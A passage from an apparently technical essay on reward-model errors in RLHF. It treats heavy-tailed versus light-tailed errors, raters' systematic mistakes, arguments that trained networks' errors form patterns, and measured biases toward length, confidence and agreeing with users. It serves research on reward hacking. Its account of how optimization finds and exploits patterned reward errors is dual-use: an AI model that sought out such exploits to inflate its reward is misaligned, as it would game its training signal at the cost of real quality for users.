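This calculation requires the average of exp(e/β) to be finite, and a heavy tail makes it infinite for every β. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the score is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score while their KL divergence from the starting policy stays arbitrarily close to zero. These policies behave like the starting policy except that they produce extremely high-scoring responses slightly more often. For example, suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Raising the probability of an error above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds at least 10 points to the average, with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, adding 10 points requires a KL divergence of 50 nats.

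Errors on a finite set of responses can't strictly have a heavy tail, but they can follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to the largest error. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined the scores from real reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. A gradient-based search found sequences with higher scores, but they were so improbable that a policy using the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the initial policy and raise its average score by less than 0.03 points.

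Kwa and colleagues take light-tailed scores as a strong indication of light-tailed errors. That is reasonable for ordinary errors, because a heavy tail in the error would normally show up in the score. The evidence is weaker for rare errors. If a reward model badly overrated one response in a million, 16,000 samples would have less than a 2% chance of including such a response.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, true reward should keep rising in the long run, but Gao and colleagues saw it decline. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because error and true reward are dependent, since responses with high errors may have features that people dislike. They also mention that better search might reveal heavy tails, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used might have had them. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the decline to responses unlike the training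 data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

### Whether an error can be independent of R*

The error is defined as the score minus the true judgment, R*. If the score and R* are unrelated functions with the same variance, the error has a correlation of −0.71 with R*. Selecting for high scores then does not improve true quality, although the score can still be written as R* plus error. Assuming that the error is independent of R* therefore means assuming that the reward model already reflects true quality in full and only adds something to it.

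A defender of the assumption can reply that unrelated functions are a poor comparison, because training makes the reward model approximate R*. Errors then arise where the reward model responds to something R* lacks, such as a trick that fools the raters, or misses something R* includes. This reply works for the features the reward model adds, which may vary independently of quality, but as it stands it fails for the features the model misses. If a reward model ignores factual accuracy, accurate answers have higher true rewards and lower errors (learned reward minus R*).

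Rescaling the score removes some of this dependence. If the score and the true judgment are positively correlated, multiplying the score by a suitable constant makes the error uncorrelated with R*. When both are normal, as in the earlier calculation, the error is then independent of R*. With other distributions, a harmful dependence can remain even when the average error is zero at every level of quality.

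Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence "seems to be violated in practice", and they show how fragile their positive result is with an example. True reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad responses. Yet a score of at least 6 is more than a million times as likely to come from a middling response with a large error as from a response that is really that good. As the threshold rises, true reward stops improving. The paper gives its limit as 0, but it is 1, because the best middling responses need the smallest errors to reach the threshold. True reward would keep rising if the same errors occurred at every level of quality, so being more accurate about the best responses makes this reward model worse to optimize.

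Such errors violate invariance because they occur only among responses of middling quality, so knowing R* helps locate them. More generally, random placement makes error and quality very nearly independent in a large set of responses, so any dependence that remains after rescaling is evidence against random placement.

### The dispute over raters' mistakes

People make the comparisons that train a reward model, and they make mistakes. Gao and colleagues distinguish the gap between the reward model and its labels from the gap between the labels and what people intend. Their example of the second is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If R* is the raters' own judgment, copying their mistakes is not an error, but if R* is a more careful judgment, the copied mistakes are part of e.

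Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their answers must then also predict their mistakes, so a reward model that learns the answers faithfully will learn the mistakes too. He concludes that perfectly maximizing the rewards that people assign would kill them. If he is right that the errors are regular, they are not placed at random, and a short description of them is what a searcher needs to find exploits. His conclusion that people would die needs further assumptions about how strong the optimizer is and how bad the highest-rated outcomes are.

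In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. John Wentworth replies that the word "bias" misleadingly suggests that the ratings are approximately right. He thinks human ratings are far from what people want in many situations, and that the problem is failure to generalize rather than imprecision. An approximation that is accurate everywhere would be safe to optimize.

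If no error is larger than δ in either direction, the response with the highest score is at most 2δ worse than the best response. Errors can raise its score by at most δ and lower the best response's score by at most δ, so if the gap were larger than 2δ, the best response would still score higher. This is true wherever the errors lie, so even strongly patterned errors do little harm if they are all small.

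Tyre offers a counterexample from his own life. At 20 he tried to maximize the number of pages he read per day, and he drifted toward easy books. He doubts that this was a failure to generalize, since easy books aren't unusual. The measure had a large error on familiar inputs, and the error could be predicted from how easy a book was to read. Wentworth's condition that the approximation be accurate everywhere covers this case, but his explanation about generalization fits it less well.

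Neural networks can learn well despite many wrong labels, which suggests that biased ratings might reduce performance only a little. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labeled examples for each correctly labeled one. The best network still recognized more than 90% of clean test images. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy, given enough data, when wrong labels are spread evenly over the classes. With ten classes, this holds as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong.

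But these results hold only while the correct label is the most common one. In one test, Rolnick and colleagues added 20 noisy labels per clean one and made some wrong classes more likely than others. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one. The noise could depend on the true class but not on the individual image, so the network could not learn which images of a class had wrong labels.

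The same distinction applies to preference labels. If people prefer the better of two answers 95% of the time and a random fifth of the labels are flipped, the better answer still wins 77% of comparisons. Its learned lead shrinks from 3 points to 1.2 but stays positive. In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, random noise changed 33.6% of the labels and the growth law still fitted. If raters instead prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth 60% of the time, the reward model learns a lead of 0.4 for the falsehood, and more labels only make that estimate more precise. Tolerance of random noise is therefore a good reason to expect random mistakes to average out, but not shared ones.

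The positions lead to different predictions about new reward models. If errors occur at random and independently in each training run, two models trained on separate sets of comparisons should have nearly uncorrelated errors, and averaging four models should halve the typical error. If Yudkowsky is right, models trained on similar raters should share many errors, and neither averaging the models nor collecting more labels from those raters would remove them. If Wentworth is right, errors should grow as responses become less like the training data, even for a reward model that does well on familiar responses. If the argument from label noise is right, errors should shrink as comparisons accumulate, wherever most raters prefer the better answer.

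## Why a trained network's errors are not placed at random

A reward model is a program of limited size, and there are far more ways to arrange errors over responses than there are programs of that size. This rules out permutation invariance, but it doesn't show where the errors are or whether a search could use their pattern. The reasons to expect a usable pattern are how scores change between similar responses and how training sets those scores.

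### More rearrangements than networks

A reward model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits of parameters, so networks of this design can compute at most 2^(1.28 × 10¹¹) different functions.

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a fixed prompt has 128,000³, or about 2.1 × 10¹⁵, possible responses of exactly three tokens. If a network gives half of these responses a high score and the other half a low one, there are about 2^(2.1 × 10¹⁵) ways to choose which half scores high. That exponent is about 16,000 times the exponent in the number of possible networks, so networks of this design can compute only a tiny fraction of these rearrangements. The rest have probability zero, whereas an invariant distribution would make every rearrangement as probable as the original.

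Streeter proves a general version. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits. If one of them computes a function with at least 2^(k+1) rearrangements, some rearrangement has no program that short, so the set of functions with such programs is not closed under permutation. For 32-byte inputs and one-byte values, the argument works even for programs of up to about 9 × 10⁷⁷ bits. Streeter notes for comparison that the universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

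Functions with short programs are rare. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) gives the standard bound: for a random string of n bits, the probability that a program of at most n − k bits prints it is at most 2^(1−k). Fewer than one string in 500,000 can be compressed by even 20 bits. A network that computes 2.1 × 10¹⁵ high-or-low scores from 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits of parameters compresses the list of scores by more than 99.99%.

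The same count works for errors. With R* fixed, each network has exactly one error function, R̂ − R*, so there are no more error functions than networks, however complicated R* is. If human judgment takes 10¹⁵ bits to write down, each error function might also need a very long description, but subtracting the same R* from every network's scores still adds no functions. If an error is positive for about half of the responses, the possible networks again produce almost none of the ways to rearrange it across responses.

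This violation of invariance is large, unlike some of those detected by counting closed sets. If real reward models have error functions that come from networks of this design and are positive for about half of the responses, the set of such functions has probability 1. Its probability under any invariant distribution is practically zero, because the networks' error functions are such a small share of the rearrangements. The total variation distance ε is therefore close to 1, its maximum, and the earlier bound of 2ε no longer restricts how much two search methods can differ.

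In practice the number of possible reward models is even smaller, because developers start from a pretrained network and train it on a limited number of comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used Skywork, a public set of about 77,000 comparisons. If the starting network, the texts and the random seed stay the same and only the raters' choices vary, training can produce at most 2^77,000 reward models. That is fewer than the roughly 2^128,000 ways to give half of the 128,000 one-token answers a high score, so even errors on single tokens cannot be invariant under permutation in this case.

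### What the count does not rule out

A few isolated exploits can still be anywhere. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) discusses functions that are 0 everywhere except at one input, called the needle. Such a function has a short description wherever the needle is, because the description only has to give the needle's position. For three-token responses, this takes 51 bits.

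By the same counting, the network's 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits of parameters are enough to specify about 6.5 billion arbitrarily placed exploits among the three-token responses, or about three per million. Blind search would find one in about 320,000 tries. There are about 5 × 10⁵¹⁰ responses of 100 tokens, and specifying the position of one takes about 1,700 bits, so the parameters can specify fewer than 80 million of them. If exploits are common enough among these longer responses for blind search ever to find one, their positions cannot be arbitrary.

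The count also does not restrict errors within a small sample. Labeling 8,192 responses as high or low takes 8,192 bits, which is less than the information in 77,000 comparisons. So the errors in a typical experiment could look random even though the errors over all responses are not.

Even when a pattern exists, a search may be unable to use it. Imagine a reward model that encrypts each response with a secret 256-bit key and overrates the response if the last 13 bits of the result are all zero. About one response in 8,192 would be overrated. The program is short, and there are only 2^256 possible keys, so the distribution of errors is very far from invariant. But if the cipher is secure, nobody who sees only the scores can distinguish these errors from random ones in a feasible amount of time. Finding an overrated response would take about 8,192 tries on average, as in blind search, and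 a method that did clearly better would be a way to break the cipher. (Someone with access to the network's parameters might find the key there.)

Streeter illustrates his theorem with another short program, which numbers the inputs, divides each number by the count of possible values, and returns the remainder. This function also spreads its values evenly over the inputs, but they repeat in a regular cycle that anyone can recognize after trying a few inputs. Both this function and the cipher have short descriptions, so description length cannot explain why this function is easy to search and the cipher is hard.

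Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by assuming that simple functions are more likely. They give each function a probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. When the set of inputs is large, this distribution is not invariant under permutation of inputs. A needle at the first input has a description of fixed length, while a needle at some other input needs at least log₂|X| − 1 bits. Some search methods therefore find the maximum sooner than others. But the average number of tries grows in proportion to the number of inputs for every method, because needle functions are simple enough to keep a fixed share of the total probability, and every method needs an average of (|X| + 1)/2 tries when the needle is equally likely to be at any input.

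It is doubtful that this second result matters much in practice, because the share may be tiny. For a search method with a 100-bit description, one of the constants in the paper is on the order of 2^(−100), and Everitt and colleagues call the forced growth mainly theoretical. But they are right that a function's simplicity is not enough to predict how hard it is to search. So an argument that search can exploit a reward model's errors must identify a particular kind of pattern in them.

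### Errors of similar responses

One possible reason is that similar responses have similar errors. Call two responses neighbors if replacing one token turns one into the other. Igel and Toussaint prove that the only neighborhood relations preserved by every permutation are the two trivial ones, in which all pairs are neighbors or none are. A permutation can therefore move the errors of two neighboring responses to two unrelated ones.

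Invariance is hard to believe because, as Streeter shows, it requires the expected difference between the values at two inputs to be the same for every pair. In his example from genetic algorithms, two individuals that share 98% of their genes would be no more likely to have similar fitness than two that share 2%. For a reward model, deleting a comma from an answer would change the error as much, on average, as replacing the whole answer.

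A limit on how much the error can change between neighboring responses also rules out invariance. Suppose errors range from −5 to +5, and no one-token edit changes the error by more than 3. Some permutation assigns errors of −5 and +5 to two responses that differ by one token. The rearranged function then has a step of 10, which exceeds the limit, so it has probability zero while the original does not. Igel and Toussaint prove this for any set of functions in which the largest step between neighbors is smaller than the largest range.

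A smooth reward model can still have a steep error, because true quality can change abruptly. If an answer about Australia's capital changes from "Canberra" to "Sydney", its true quality falls sharply. A reward model that misses the mistake gives almost the same score, so the error jumps. The steepness result still holds as long as no single jump covers the whole range of errors.

It does not apply to a function that is 1 for exploits and 0 for everything else, because any exploit next to a harmless response already produces the largest possible step. For this case, Igel and Toussaint have a result about local optima, which are inputs with better values than all their neighbors. Their example is the parity function, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Changing any bit changes the value, so every input with value 1 is a local optimum. These make up half of all inputs,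 the most possible. A set of functions that excludes such extreme cases but allows other arrangements of the same values is not closed under permutation.

Responses can have the same checkerboard structure. If the first two tokens of a three-token response are free and the third is a checksum of them, changing any single token breaks the match. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000², or about 16 billion, such responses, and no two are neighbors. If exploits occurred at exactly these responses, finding one would give no reason to try its neighbors. Under invariance, this arrangement would be as probable as one in which the same number of exploits form clusters. If a small change to an exploit usually produces another exploit, clusters are more probable and invariance fails.

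*Free lunches on the discrete Lipschitz class* (Jiang and Chen, 2011) shows that a search can benefit from a limit on how steeply a function changes. The paper considers all functions whose values differ by at most K between neighbors, where K is less than the full range of values. All search methods perform equally well on this class only if every input is a neighbor of every other. The paper's method picks inputs at random until one reaches a target value, then tries that input's neighbors. If the input beats the target by at least K, all its neighbors must reach the target too. For instance, if a response is overrated by 8 points and no single edit changes the error by more than 3, every response one edit away is overrated by at least 5.

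To measure the gain, Jiang and Chen generated 2,050 random functions on a line of a million points, with steps of at most 100 between neighbors and values up to a million. Random search without repeats took about 497,000 tries on average to find the lowest point. The best version of their method took about 80,000, and it was at least 20% faster on every function. A point on a line has only two neighbors, but a three-token response has about 384,000. Trying them all would take more tries than many blind searches do, so we can't assume the sixfold gain carries over to text.

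Whether trained networks avoid checkerboards and ciphers is partly an empirical question. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) study the transformer, the network design behind current language models. They define a function's sensitivity at a string of bits as the number of single-bit changes that alter the output. Parity on N bits has sensitivity N at every input. They prove that, once inputs are long enough, a transformer with random parameters almost surely computes a function with low sensitivity at many inputs. Functions that lack such inputs occupy zero volume in parameter space, and Kövér and colleagues conclude that transformers cannot learn them.

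The cipher belongs to this excluded group. Each single-bit change to its input alters a given output bit about half of the time, so an input has sensitivity zero with probability about 2^(−N), and only about one of the 2^N inputs will. In experiments, Kövér and colleagues found that the bias toward low sensitivity persisted after training, and that transformers reliably learned whether a string had more ones than zeros. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) gives a related reason. Transformers that fit highly sensitive functions must sit in very steep minima of the training loss, so small changes to their parameters ruin the fit.

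These results make a learned cipher implausible but do not rule it out for reward models. The proof covers networks with random parameters and bit strings of unlimited length, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained network and reads limited text. The proof also excludes even a function as simple as returning the first bit of the input, because that function has sensitivity 1 everywhere. Whether the proof excludes a function is therefore a poor guide to whether networks can learn it at ordinary lengths.

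### How training spreads an error

Training gives a more direct reason to expect patterns, because a reward model does not learn a separate score for each response. Write h(x) for the internal state at the end of a response, a list of several thousand numbers, and w for the weights of the final linear layer, so that the score is w · h(x) plus a constant. If training adjusts only w, one comparison between a chosen response c and a rejected response r changes the score of any other response x by

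η · (1 − σ(R̂(c) − R̂(r))) · (h(c) − h(r)) · h(x),

where η is the step size. The change depends on x only through the last product, which measures how far x has the properties that distinguish c from r. Suppose a rater wrongly chooses a confident false answer over a hesitant true one. If the internal state represents confidence, the update raises the scores of confident answers to unrelated questions as well. In practice training also changes the earlier layers, but one comparison still affects many responses through the parameters they share.

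Raters' shared habits produce errors of the same kind. Let g(x) measure a feature such as confident tone, and suppose that raters choose as if the quality of a response were R*(x) + b·g(x), where R* is a more careful judgment and b is the extra weight they give to tone. With enough comparisons, the reward model that best fits their choices is R* + b·g, apart from a constant. Its error is then

e(x) = b · g(x).

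All responses with the same tone have the same error, however many comparisons the same raters add.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

The preference data contain no direct evidence about most responses. Two reward models can fit the same comparisons equally well and disagree about all other responses. Lukas (2025), summarizing a paper written with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others, analyzes the harm this can cause. If a harmful type of answer makes up one in 100,000 training examples, the reward model can have the largest possible error on it while adding only 0.00001 of the reward's range to the average error. A policy that optimizes the score may then produce that type of answer all the time.

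The paper proves that a small enough average error guarantees a good policy if the training data cover every possible input. But the required error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest input. With 5 × 10⁵¹⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, some response must have a probability below 10⁻⁵¹⁰, so no real reward model could meet the requirement. Better data do not solve the problem, because if 100 harmful policies give answers that do not overlap, at least one policy's answers make up no more than 1% of any training set. A reward model with an average error of 1% can then be completely wrong about that policy's answers.

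Lukas illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space would be very rare in the training data, so a reward model could overrate them with almost no effect on its training loss. Lukas calls this a worst-case analysis, and deep learning often does better than the worst case. The analysis also does not show that the errors would have a pattern, because the data would be just as compatible with random scores for unfamiliar answers. The pattern has to come from whatever else determines those scores. Here, a network that scores answers through shared features would probably overrate the whole emoji style or none of it, so finding one overrated answer would suggest how to find many more.

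### Values inherited from pretraining

Where a reward model's errors fall depends partly on the language model it starts from. Christian and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. They used 54 variants of a question about the best or worst thing in the world and ranked one-word answers by the scores the models gave them. Psychologists had previously sorted the words into agency, which covers individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "family").

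When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The order reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. They also appeared among the highest scores, which matter most for optimization. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model.

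The language models showed the same preferences before reward-model training. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to these words as answers, and found the same split in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions. They also compared every pairing of a Gemma 2 and a Llama 3 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model leaned toward "Freedom" and the Gemma model toward "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

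Public reward models differ in many ways besides their starting point, so the team also trained its own from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same comparisons, settings and loss for both. With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With a different dataset, increasing the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 reduced the gap, and it took about 100,000 to largely remove it. But reward models built on a third language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, still differed from the Llama-based ones at 106,000 comparisons. A public pair that other developers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still had a striking gap, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves some of the starting model's abilities.

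This is evidence about errors even though nobody measured R*. If two reward models on the same scale are meant to copy the same human judgment, R* cancels when we subtract one from the other:

R̂₁(x) − R̂₂(x) = (R*(x) + e₁(x)) − (R*(x) + e₂(x)) = e₁(x) − e₂(x).

A systematic difference between two reward models' scores is therefore a systematic difference between their errors. Similar reasoning applies to the ranks that Christian and colleagues compared. There is only one true ranking, so at least one of the two models must misrank words in a way that depends on their meaning. If the errors were invariant under permutation, retraining from the same starting model would be equally likely to favor any group of words, but the favored group was predictable from the language model's own probabilities.

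The experiments cover only short answers, as did the 2025 study in which Christian and colleagues scored whole vocabularies. Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a bad answer. The experiments show that errors can have a predictable direction, but not that this direction leads to exploits. Still, someone who knows which public language model a reward model started from can guess some of its errors before seeing any scores.

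## Testing the assumption against measured errors

A permutation test can check whether a reward model's errors follow a given feature, such as response length. A researcher measures the errors on many responses and computes their correlation with the feature. The researcher then shuffles the errors randomly among the responses, recomputes the correlation, and repeats both steps thousands of times. If the errors are invariant under permutation, the original correlation should look like a typical shuffled one.

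### The shuffle test

The test requires no assumption about the sizes of the errors, because shuffling leaves their values unchanged and invariance makes every arrangement of those values equally probable. Suppose 9 of 10,000 shuffles give a correlation at least as large as the real one. Including the real arrangement, that is 10 in 10,001, so under invariance, a correlation this large would occur in about one test in a thousand.

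Correlations computed after shuffling average zero, with the standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1) given earlier. For 1,000 responses this is 0.032. If the measured correlation between length and error is 0.2, it is about 6 standard deviations from zero, and fewer than one shuffle in a billion would reach it. With 100 responses, the same correlation is only 2 standard deviations from zero, and about one shuffle in twenty would match it. With 100,000 responses, a correlation of 0.02 is as conclusive as 0.2 is with 1,000, so the test can detect a pattern that accounts for very little of the error.

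The test can make random errors look patterned when a researcher tries many features. Among 100 features unrelated to the errors, the strongest correlation is typically about 2.7 standard deviations from zero. The researcher should therefore also record the strongest correlation across all the features in every shuffle, or choose the feature on half of the responses and test it on the other half.

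The shuffling should also stay within each prompt. A reward model's scores can have a different offset for each prompt, and some prompts call for longer answers than others. Together, these differences can produce a correlation between length and error across prompts, even if length never affects which response to a prompt scores highest.

Choosing responses by their scores causes a different problem. A bad response must have a larger error than a good one to get the same high score. Among high-scoring responses, error therefore falls as quality rises, and any feature of good responses will seem to predict low error.

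Random noise in the measured true judgment instead weakens real correlations. If the noise varies as much as the error itself, a correlation of 0.2 shrinks to 0.14, which is about 4.5 standard deviations from zero for 1,000 responses. A correlation near zero is weak evidence for invariance, because the measurements may be too noisy or the errors may correlate with a feature that nobody tested.

### When a preference for length is an error

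In 2023, Singhal and colleagues reported that reward models often give long responses high scores regardless of how helpful they are, according to Shinoda and colleagues. A correlation between length and score is not enough to show this, because longer answers can be better. For any feature g,

Cov(g, R̂) = Cov(g, R*) + Cov(g, e).

The first term on the right is legitimate, since it reflects what people actually value. Only the second term concerns the error.

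The two terms can have opposite signs. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on RewardBench 2, a standard collection of prompts with better and worse answers. All five models gave longer responses higher scores, with rank correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.61. Yet in a controlled test on math problems, described below, four of the five penalized long answers. Judging these four by the correlation alone would suggest that they overrate length.

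One way to isolate the second term is to subtract a gold score, as Gao and colleagues did. Another is to edit a response so that one feature changes and its quality does not. If x′ is the edited version of x and R*(x′) = R*(x), the true judgment cancels:

R̂(x′) − R̂(x) = e(x′) − e(x).

If the errors are invariant under permutation, the two errors in each pair are equally likely to occur in either order. The edited version should therefore score higher in half of the pairs, excluding ties. With 1,000 pairs, the standard deviation of this share is 1.6 percentage points. The same method works for a hedge, a compliment or a few redundant spaces, but it is difficult to make an edit that changes nothing else people care about.

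Researchers can also take pairs that people have already judged and compare a reward model's accuracy when the better answer is longer with its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. If the two groups are equally hard, errors unrelated to length should give the same accuracy in both. Shinoda and colleagues made this comparison on the original RewardBench. FsfairX, the reward model that narrowly preferred the false answer about autumn leaves, chose the better answer 95.1% of the time when that answer was longer and 77.9% of the time when it was shorter. Two other reward models had gaps of about one percentage point or less, which suggests that the groups are about equally hard.

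Subtracting a thousandth of a point per character from FsfairX's scores also raised its overall accuracy, from 86.7% to 89.7%. If its preference for length had only reflected better content, removing part of that preference should have lowered accuracy. The same correction barely changed the accuracy of GRM, one of the other two reward models, which had little length bias to remove.

A reward model can pass this test on one benchmark and fail a similar test on another. The largest model compared, with 70 billion parameters, had almost no length gap on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to style, it chose the better answer 92.8% of the time when that answer was more stylish, but only 52.4% of the time when it was less stylish.

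### Overcorrecting for length

For their controlled test, Fein and colleagues had a language model solve grade-school math problems 100 times each. They kept a correct solution and an incorrect one of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. The language model then rewrote the correct solution to be much longer, averaging 477 words, with the same final answer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

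| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, does better than chance only when the correct solution is long. The other four do worse when it is long. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce a bias toward short ones.

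All five reward models scored the same texts, and the true judgment of a text does not depend on which model scores it. Padding helped DeBERTa and hurt AllenAI-Llama-8B, so at least one of these models must have errors that depend on padding. This holds even if padding makes a solution worse and a lower score is partly deserved.

Fein and colleagues also traced the bias inside the networks. They computed the average internal state for long correct solutions, subtracted the average for short ones, and removed the resulting direction from the state before the final layer computed a score. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, accuracy on long correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while accuracy on short ones stayed between 81% and 82%. One would expect this if the network scores responses through shared features. But in best-of-64 selection on other math problems, the correction raised average accuracy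 across the five models only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so a bias that is obvious in edited pairs can matter much less among the responses a policy normally writes.

### Hedging, answer order and writing style

To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…", each followed by the same answer. When the answer is wrong, the hedged version should be at least as good as the direct one, so if errors are invariant under permutation, it should score higher at least half of the time. It scored higher less than half of the time in 19 of the 20 combinations of five reward models and four question sets. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher on 2.4% of 13,542 questions, which is more than 100 standard deviations below one half.

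Hedging also hurt correct answers, reducing how often the reward models scored them above incorrect ones by an average of 22.6 percentage points. This result depends less on taste. People may disagree about how to rank two wrong answers, but few would prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one if they knew which was which. Raters who cannot tell which answer is correct may well choose the confident one, so this counts as an error only if R* is a more careful judgment than theirs.

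The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also affected accuracy. Moving the correct option from A to B, C or D changes the text of the prompt, which creates a new input, but it should not change the quality of the correct answer. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was between 7.6 and 27.7 percentage points on math questions and between 0.8 and 15.0 on MMLU. When the prompt listed the options in a sentence, DeBERTa did better with the correct option last, and the newer models generally did better with it first.

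The evidence on writing style is weaker. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under a particular language model than under a typical model in a panel of ten, and correlated this measure with each reward model's scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Randomly shuffling the 4,800 values would give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.014, so even 0.1 is about 7 standard deviations from zero. But these are correlations with the score rather than the error, and some language models may assign higher probability to good answers than others do, in which case part of the correlation is legitimate.

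### Agreeing with the user

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities (reported in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026). Reward models trained on such choices will probably overrate agreement.

Fein and colleagues tested this with questions for which a reward model gave the correct option the highest score. They then added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models switched to the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. AllenAI-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, switched in 58%.

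The agreement bias was harder to remove than the length bias. On math questions, deleting the agreement direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B made it follow wrong suggestions 89% of the time instead of 76%. On questions it had originally got wrong, the rate at which it followed correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28%. Agreement is useful evidence when the user is right, so a reward model may have no separate component for harmful agreement. Errors can therefore follow a feature that people easily recognize and still have no simple correction.

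Shapira and colleagues generated 128 responses to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. They instructed a language model to support the user in 64 of the responses and to correct the user in the other 64. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses supporting the user had the higher average score.

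Averaging 64 responses on each side removes most of the effect of randomly placed errors. If σ is the standard deviation of the errors on a prompt, the difference between the two average errors would typically be

σ · √(1/64 + 1/64) ≈ 0.18σ.

If corrective responses are better by the same amount on every prompt, that advantage must be only about 0.07σ for random errors to reverse the ranking on 35% of prompts. A reward model with errors that large would choose a single correct response over a single incorrect one just 52% of the time. The 64 agreeing responses more plausibly share an error.

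A further experiment supports this. Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by whether responses that agreed with the user had the higher average score, then applied best-of-n to responses from a different language model. As n increased, the share of winning responses that agreed with the user rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. If the differences among the first 128 scores had been due to chance, they would not have predicted the results for new responses.

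It is less clear that agreement itself causes the bias. The two groups of responses came from different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or emotional tone, so the reward models may have been responding to an encouraging style. A few prompts also have no wrong answer, such as one where the user suggests that the assistant's favorite color is blue. The uncertainty about style matters for correcting the bias, but invariance fails if errors vary with any property that separates the two groups.

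### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues (2025) scored every token in the vocabularies of ten reward models, so they could look for patterns without sampling. They compared the scores with word frequency in English. Common words scored significantly higher in all ten models with a prompt for the best thing ever, in eight with a prompt for the greatest, and in seven with a prompt for the worst.

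Positive words are more common than negative ones, which could explain the reward models' preference for common words for "best" and "greatest". After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word is, the preference remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The result for "worst" is the most telling because positive words are poor answers to that question, so their higher frequency had been hiding part of the effect. Christian and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from the language models on which the reward models were built.

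This too is a pattern in scores, not necessarily in errors, because a familiar word may be a better answer than an obscure one. Nobody has human ratings for a whole vocabulary, so the team used the website EloEverything, the source of the 1.8 million "Which do you rank higher?" choices mentioned earlier, to compare the reward models with people. The models scored each of the site's roughly 7,500 items as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

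Some of the largest disagreements between people and the models fall into recognizable groups. People ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th and "Black people" about 203rd, while the models' average ranks for them were about 5,900 and 6,600. "Universe" came first among people and about 320th among the models. Christian and colleagues think that training against harmful content may have led the models to rank sexual terms and the names of minority groups low, because such words often appear in rejected responses. They noticed these patterns after seeing the results, so a proper shuffle test would need new items. But at least two of the reward models had also ranked words for minority groups near the bottom of their vocabularies.

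### Agreement between reward models

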